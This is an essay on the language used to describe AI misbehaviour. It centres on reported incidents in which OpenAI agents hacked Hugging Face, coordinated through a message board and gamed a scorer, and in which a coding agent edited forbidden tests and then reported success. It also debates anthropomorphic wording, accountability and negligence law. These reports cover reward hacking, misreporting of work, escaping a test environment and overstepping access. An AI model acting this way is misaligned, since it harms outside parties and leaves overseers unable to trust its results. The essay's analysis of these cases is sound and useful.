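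The comparison with water has a similar weakness. Water flows round a rock, but it never climbs a hill to reach lower ground on the other side. The agents at OpenAI set up a message board and studied the scorer, though neither activity directly earned them any passes. An engineer who thought of them as water would not have expected this. Seth is right if he means only that a mechanism produced every step, but that doesn't settle which words best describe the mechanism.

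In her Bloomberg Opinion column *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Parmy Olson objects that Patel's story distracts from the failures of people at OpenAI. She notes that neither report mentions civilizations. OpenAI's explanation was reward hacking, extreme persistence on difficult tasks and unauthorised communication, none of which requires loyalty or a fear of death. She borrows the critic Steven Poole's term "unspeak" for words that hide an argument in a description. The word "civilization" can lead readers to imagine motives and a society before anyone has established that either exists.

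Olson adds that a scientist could describe a viral infection in Patel's style. Biologists do something similar when they call a bacterium a cheat, but they first define the word in terms of fitness, so people who read the definition don't assume the bacterium has motives. Olson's example is therefore a stronger argument against using such words without a definition than against using them at all.

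Consciousness aside, "civilization" also misleads by suggesting that the agents are as varied as people. Eryk Salvaggio argues in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that "1,200 agents" means one model run 1,200 times. By his own account there were two models, though one supplied about 95 percent of the agents involved. People with different histories may notice one another's mistakes, whereas copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake.

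Patel defended himself in an addendum, writing that he would not hesitate to use the word for an alien species that formed a secret channel, organised hierarchies and gave up individuals for shared goals. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes him as seeing no value in avoiding the language of intention when behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without it. Olson quotes the same sentence with "difficult" in place of "impossible". "Impossible" is too strong, because OpenAI made some sense of the behaviour in drier terms. The weaker claim is more plausible, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with research for the essay, told Axios much the same.

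The critics' own wording supports Mallen. Olson, who counts herself among those who need to be more careful, opens her column with agents that "deceived their human overseers", although the METR and Redwood investigators found that agents wanting to falsify their records reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. An expert quoted by Scientific American denied that the model had gone rogue and then said that its way out "was to cheat, basically". A guest on PBS rejected "rogue", "scheming" and "cheating", but still described the models as pursuing an objective and trying to achieve goals. Almost everyone in the dispute used some words that imply purpose, but they disagreed about which words went too far.

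### Does human-like description predict better?

Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, makes the most useful argument on Patel's side, because it doesn't depend on what the agents felt. He compares the explanation that the agents behind the break-in decided to work together towards their goals with the explanation that they were algorithms conditioned by training to take certain actions. Both fit the facts, but he thinks the first explains far more. If the agents decided to work together, we would expect them to collaborate without immediate benefit, divide into planners and executors, persuade one another to make sacrifices, and sometimes argue or refuse. Someone who regards them as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each of these behaviours.

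Goedecke does not think using such words commits him to any claim about an inner life. People say that Amazon "wants" something even when no individual employee does, and that Hamlet wants justice even though he is only words on a page. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess move better than "Stockfish is multiplying numbers" does. Goedecke acknowledges that this is Dennett's intentional stance.

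Goedecke's evidence is weaker than his argument because he chose his four behaviours after they had occurred. People cooperate, but they also compete and inform on one another, so "human-like" would have fitted equally well if the swarm had quarrelled and broken up. A description that fits every outcome doesn't help predict which one will happen. He does say that people who thought of AI as human-like foresaw coordinated and self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009. That would be better evidence if someone also counted the predictions that failed.

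Comparing the agents with people also led to at least one wrong prediction. People conspiring to falsify a record would not normally write their plan where the examiner might read it, but these agents did. A narrower description, such as "these agents act to get a pass from the scorer and copy methods they read about", covers much of the cooperation without implying shame or secrecy. It can therefore be worth describing machines in terms of goals even when a full comparison with people is not justified.

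A purely mechanical description can also make a danger look smaller than it is. In July 2026, before Patel's essay, the journalist Casey Newton used Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* to answer readers who had told him that agents without agency were nothing to worry about. He wrote that people who dismiss AI risk often focus so much on definitions that they never reach the underlying problem. A company whose servers are under attack will hardly care at that moment whether the attacker is sentient. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise argues that people miss the point when they play the incident down as something less than a misaligned AI going rogue.

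Newton is right that the danger doesn't depend on sentience, but "rogue" adds little to the warning. A security team needs to know whether agents will look for a second way out after someone closes the first. If the agents tried several routes out of the test environment, saying so would give the team that information, which the word "rogue" leaves out.

### Wishful mnemonics

Computer scientists were having a version of this argument in 1976, when Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", his term for the names AI researchers gave to parts of their programs as reminders of what the code was for. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes him as saying that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034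 instead, then seeing whether one could convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

The advice works because a computer treats such names as arbitrary labels. The program runs exactly the same after the change, so anything that seems to disappear with the old name came from the name, not the program.

To apply McDermott's test to the pattern that Anthropic's researchers called "desperate", suppose they had called it pattern 17. They could still report all their results, and that the pattern came from stories about desperate characters, which is a good reason for the original name. The new name would remove only the suggestion that the model suffered, which the researchers had disclaimed. The original name therefore mostly passes the test, but a reader who sees only the name may conclude that the model suffered, which the experiment did not establish.

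A "cheating rate" can be renamed in the same way. If an evaluator called it the "off-limits action rate", the count and every comparison between models would stay the same, but readers would no longer assume that the models knew the actions were off limits.

The words that agents write about themselves need the same care. Axios quotes the phrase "Sacrifice rational" from one agent's log, and Gizmodo notes that the agents called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm". These words are part of the evidence, because other agents read them and may have acted on them. But writing "sacrifice" doesn't prove that an agent gave up something it valued. A writer can report that the agents used the word without using it to describe what they did.

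McDermott asked researchers to justify the words they used. Bender and Inie go further and want to replace most of them. They object to verbs of thought, including "ignore", because only something that can pay attention can ignore, and to verbs of communication, such as "told" and "lied", because these imply an intention to communicate. They also object to sentences that put the system "in the driver's seat", such as "the model creates realistic video". They would have writers describe what people use systems to do, and what a system is "good for" rather than "good at".

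Describing what people use the software for works well when a product does what they want. "Doctors use the software to flag possible tumours" is clearer than "the AI spots tumours", and it shows who is relying on the result. It works badly for reward hacking. When a coding agent falsifies a test, no user was using it to do that, so a sentence about the user's purpose leaves out the edit, which is what needs reporting. Even "the model edited the tests" makes the system the actor, but a writer who avoids that wording has to say that the file changed while the user was running the software, which could equally describe a disk fault.

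Bender and Inie also say that human-like language promotes misplaced trust. Inie's earlier experiment gives this only mixed support. But their case against unsupported claims that machines think or lie doesn't depend on the claim about trust, because a false description is worth correcting even if it leaves trust unchanged.

### Where the people go

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) describes how such wording affects public policy. When a policy says "AI makes a decision", it merges the system producing an output with somebody choosing to act on it. People also choose the training data, the objective, the threshold at which a score counts and the setting in which the system runs. Leaving them out of the sentence makes it harder to see who should have tested what. The wording also causes problems for regulators and buyers. A contract for software that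 can "see an apple" is less useful than one that defines the image conditions, the required accuracy and the tolerated error.

Critics of the Hugging Face coverage made the same complaint about particular people. In *Going rogue* (Ahmed, 2026), the researcher Kate Crawford describes "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, business customer and user each point to somebody else. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that the model did not want to escape, and that the pressure to stay ahead of competitors works against security. Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere", a description that covers only the technology and omits the decisions made in building it. According to his essay, OpenAI had turned off the models' safety mechanisms, set tasks that no model had solved and left a route to the internet, and had not monitored the run.

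Some critics weaken this argument by overstating it. Ahmed quotes Seth telling the BBC, about an Anthropic case, that the agents were doing "exactly what human beings told them to do". The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) likewise asserts that such systems remain under their handlers' control, but says in the same sentence that the handlers had stopped watching them. Salvaggio, who is critical of the "rogue" story, concedes that nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. Rewarding a model for passing doesn't instruct it to break in, just as CoinRun's reward for touching a coin didn't instruct the agent to run past it.

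The accountability argument doesn't depend on these claims. Newton holds both that AI companies are responsible for how their models behave and that the companies don't fully control them. Goedecke argues that if some overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face for a project, people could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns had minds.

The example of the interns shows that a system can have agency while a company remains responsible, but readers may not keep both in mind. An intern can also bear part of the blame by being sued or dismissed. Roberts observes that software can't pay damages or go to prison, so blaming it has no practical effect. Both sides are too certain about whether human-like wording draws blame away from developers. In the art experiment, such wording moved responsibility towards the technologist as well as the machine.

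### One sentence, rewritten

"The model cheated by editing the tests" contains most of what the two sides disagree about. Here is a minimal neutral version for the coding agent:

> The model replaced an expected answer in a test file with the answer its code produced, and the tests then passed.

Anyone can check this against the log of commands. But programmers often correct tests that contain wrong answers, so a reader could take the edit for routine maintenance. A fuller version prevents this:

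> The user had told the model not to edit the tests. The model replaced the right answer in a test with the wrong answer its code gave, so the tests passed. It then reported success.

The fuller version is five times as long as the original sentence and still leaves out several things that "cheated" suggests. The table shows which of these are worth keeping.

| What "cheated" suggests | Is it true of the coding agent? | How to put it directly |
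|---|---|---|
| The model broke a rule | Yes | State the user's ban |
| The pass doesn't show that the code works | Yes | Say that the code still gives the wrong answer |
| The model will look for another way if someone locks the file | Unknown after one edit | Report what it did when the file was locked |
| The model took the ban into account when it made the edit | Unknown | Report its reasoning beforehand and the effect of a reminder |
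| The model meant to mislead the user | The edit alone doesn't show this | Report what its final message disclosed |
| The model gained something | Only in the sense that training may have rewarded passes | Say what training rewarded, if anyone knows |
| The model deserves the blame | Doesn't follow from the edit | Say who chose the task, the permissions and the checks |

The minimal version leaves out that the model broke a rule and that the pass was worthless. These omissions matter, but they are the easiest to fix, because both are plain facts about the request and the code. The neutral wording also removes the suggestion that the model knew about the ban, wanted to deceive someone, stood to benefit and should take the blame, none of which one edit establishes.

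Defenders of human-like language care most about the prediction that the model will look for another way to pass if the first is blocked. "Cheated" does suggest this, since we expect a cheat who is stopped once to try something else. But after a single edit the prediction is only a guess, so a writer can drop the word without losing anything the evidence supports. If someone has run the agent repeatedly with different files locked, and it has found a new way to pass each time, then replacing "it does whatever will produce a pass" with a record of commands would leave out a real finding.

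Leaving out a model's goal could matter in practice. A team that reads "the model edited a test file" may lock the file and think the problem is solved. In *ImpossibleBench*, locking the files worked better with some models than others. The team needs to know which kind of model it has, and it can learn this from a description of the model's goal, provided that somebody has tested for that goal.

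The original sentence is acceptable in a study that has defined "cheating" as a forbidden edit, but misleading in a news report that has not. "The model tried to get the tests to pass" needs evidence from varied runs. "The model knew it was cheating" needs evidence that it had registered the ban beforehand, such as the sharp drop in GPT-6 Astra's cheating when its instructions included "Don't cheat!". "The model was desperate to pass" needs a kind of evidence nobody has yet found a way to collect, unless the writer explains that "desperate" names a pattern.

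### Responsibility without intent

This dispute is heated largely because people fear that someone will escape blame. If a company is liable only when its machine meant harm, the company will insist that machines have no intentions, and its victims will have to prove that they do. The law has ways to avoid that argument.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin explain how a company could escape liability by using software for work that would have made a human employee liable. Many legal rules, including parts of criminal law, copyright and defamation, make liability depend on what the person who caused the harm intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin assume that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a court that applied such rules directly to a program might find that nobody had the required intention.

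Ayres and Balkin's answer is to judge conduct by objective standards, which courts already apply to people. A court can presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what they do. It can ask whether they took reasonable care, or it can hold them strictly liable, even if they did. Ayres and Balkin apply these standards to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the program. They call the program a risky agent because it acts on someone's behalf and can cause harm. They think a program that produces a defamatory statement should be compared to a defectively designed product, not a careless journalist.

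Suppose a company uses the coding agent to maintain a customer's payroll software, the agent doctors a test, and the faulty code underpays hundreds of people. A well-known American formula for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, asks whether

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm that it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. If locking the test files and having someone review the changes costs $100 per job, and leaving this out leads to a $50,000 loss in one job out of a hundred, then *P* × *L* is $500. The precaution was worth taking, and a company that skipped it was careless. (The figures are invented.) No term in the formula refers to what the agent knew or wanted.

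Findings about goals can still matter to the result, because they affect what a company should have foreseen. If published tests show that a model gets round locked files, its developer can hardly call the next such case unforeseeable. The two concerns about language conflict here, because either loaded or overly neutral wording would help the company. "The agent went rogue" makes a failure sound unforeseeable, while too neutral a description hides a known tendency to get round barriers.

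Roberts reaches a similar conclusion without the legal theory. He wants AI companies to face financial penalties so that they have a reason to recall and repair unsafe systems, as car makers do with cars. Objective standards don't work for every offence. Some, such as fraud, normally require a person who knew what they were doing, so a prosecutor would have to look for that knowledge among the company's staff. Objective standards also don't settle whether a machine could ever deserve moral blame, but a court can compensate the underpaid workers without deciding that.

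### Rules for writers

Writers on AI have proposed several ways to act on these concerns, and the right one depends partly on who is writing. For statutes, Brookings recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and reserving "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal effects. Statutes should also name the actors. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a rule could specify that a particular contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm trained by a particular developer, with defined thresholds.

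Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, defends a similarly strict standard for governments and expert committees, whose readers expect neutrality. She objects mainly to the phrase "trustworthy AI". Trust in the full sense assumes honesty or goodwill, so an official body that means only that a system is reliable can call it "reliable". She treats journalism as a grey area because journalists have some freedom to interpret. She also treats words that attribute only goal-directed behaviour to a machine as a grey area.

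In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar prefers to report incidents in the dry style of an air-crash investigation. That style works well for describing what the coding agent did. An investigator can write that the autopilot lowered the nose, that a sensor gave a false reading and that the airline had skipped an inspection, without attributing a motive to the autopilot or omitting the airline's role. The style works less well for behaviour that varies with the obstacle, because a list of events can hide the pattern that connects them.

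Another approach is to keep the everyday words and add a warning. In a passage from March 2024, reproduced in Willison (2025), the business professor Ethan Mollick tells readers that he is speaking metaphorically when he writes that an AI "thinks" or "decides", and that current systems have no consciousness or emotions. This warning is honest and takes only a paragraph, but readers learn from it only what the words don't mean. Someone who reads that a model "decided" to edit a test still can't tell whether the model compared alternatives or simply produced the edit. Readers who see only a quoted sentence will also miss the warning.

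A writer who wants to say that a model cheated can avoid most of these problems by supplying four pieces of information.

- **What the word means here.** For example, "We count an attempt as cheating if the model edits a file that the instructions put off limits, whether or not it registered the instruction." This keeps the biologists' advantage of a word with a fixed meaning, and it belongs beside the first figure that uses the word, not in an appendix.
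- **Which rule the model broke.** The writer should quote the rule or say that nobody stated one. Readers of the Palisade chess study could then see at once that the prompt had not forbidden editing the game file.
- **Which people made the relevant choices.** These include whoever set the objective, wrote the instructions, gave the system access to the file and was supposed to check the result. "OpenAI tested the agents without its usual safeguards" is more useful than "humans were to blame".
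- **What evidence there is that the model was aware of the rule.** A statement in its reasoning before the act counts for more than an apology afterwards, and a change in behaviour after a reminder is also informative. If nobody looked for such evidence, the report should say so.

Writers most often leave out the last item, which is what Summerfield and colleagues wanted from researchers who write that models "understand" what they are doing. Including it also guards against the opposite mistake of replacing every mental verb with a mechanical one. That may leave readers thinking that nobody found any sign of awareness, even though a model had written that it shouldn't open a file just before opening it.

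A headline has no room for all four, but "AI agent edits off-limits tests, then reports success" is only three words longer than the tempting "AI cheats on coding test". Readers learn from it that there was a rule and what the agent did about it, and the article can address the question of awareness.
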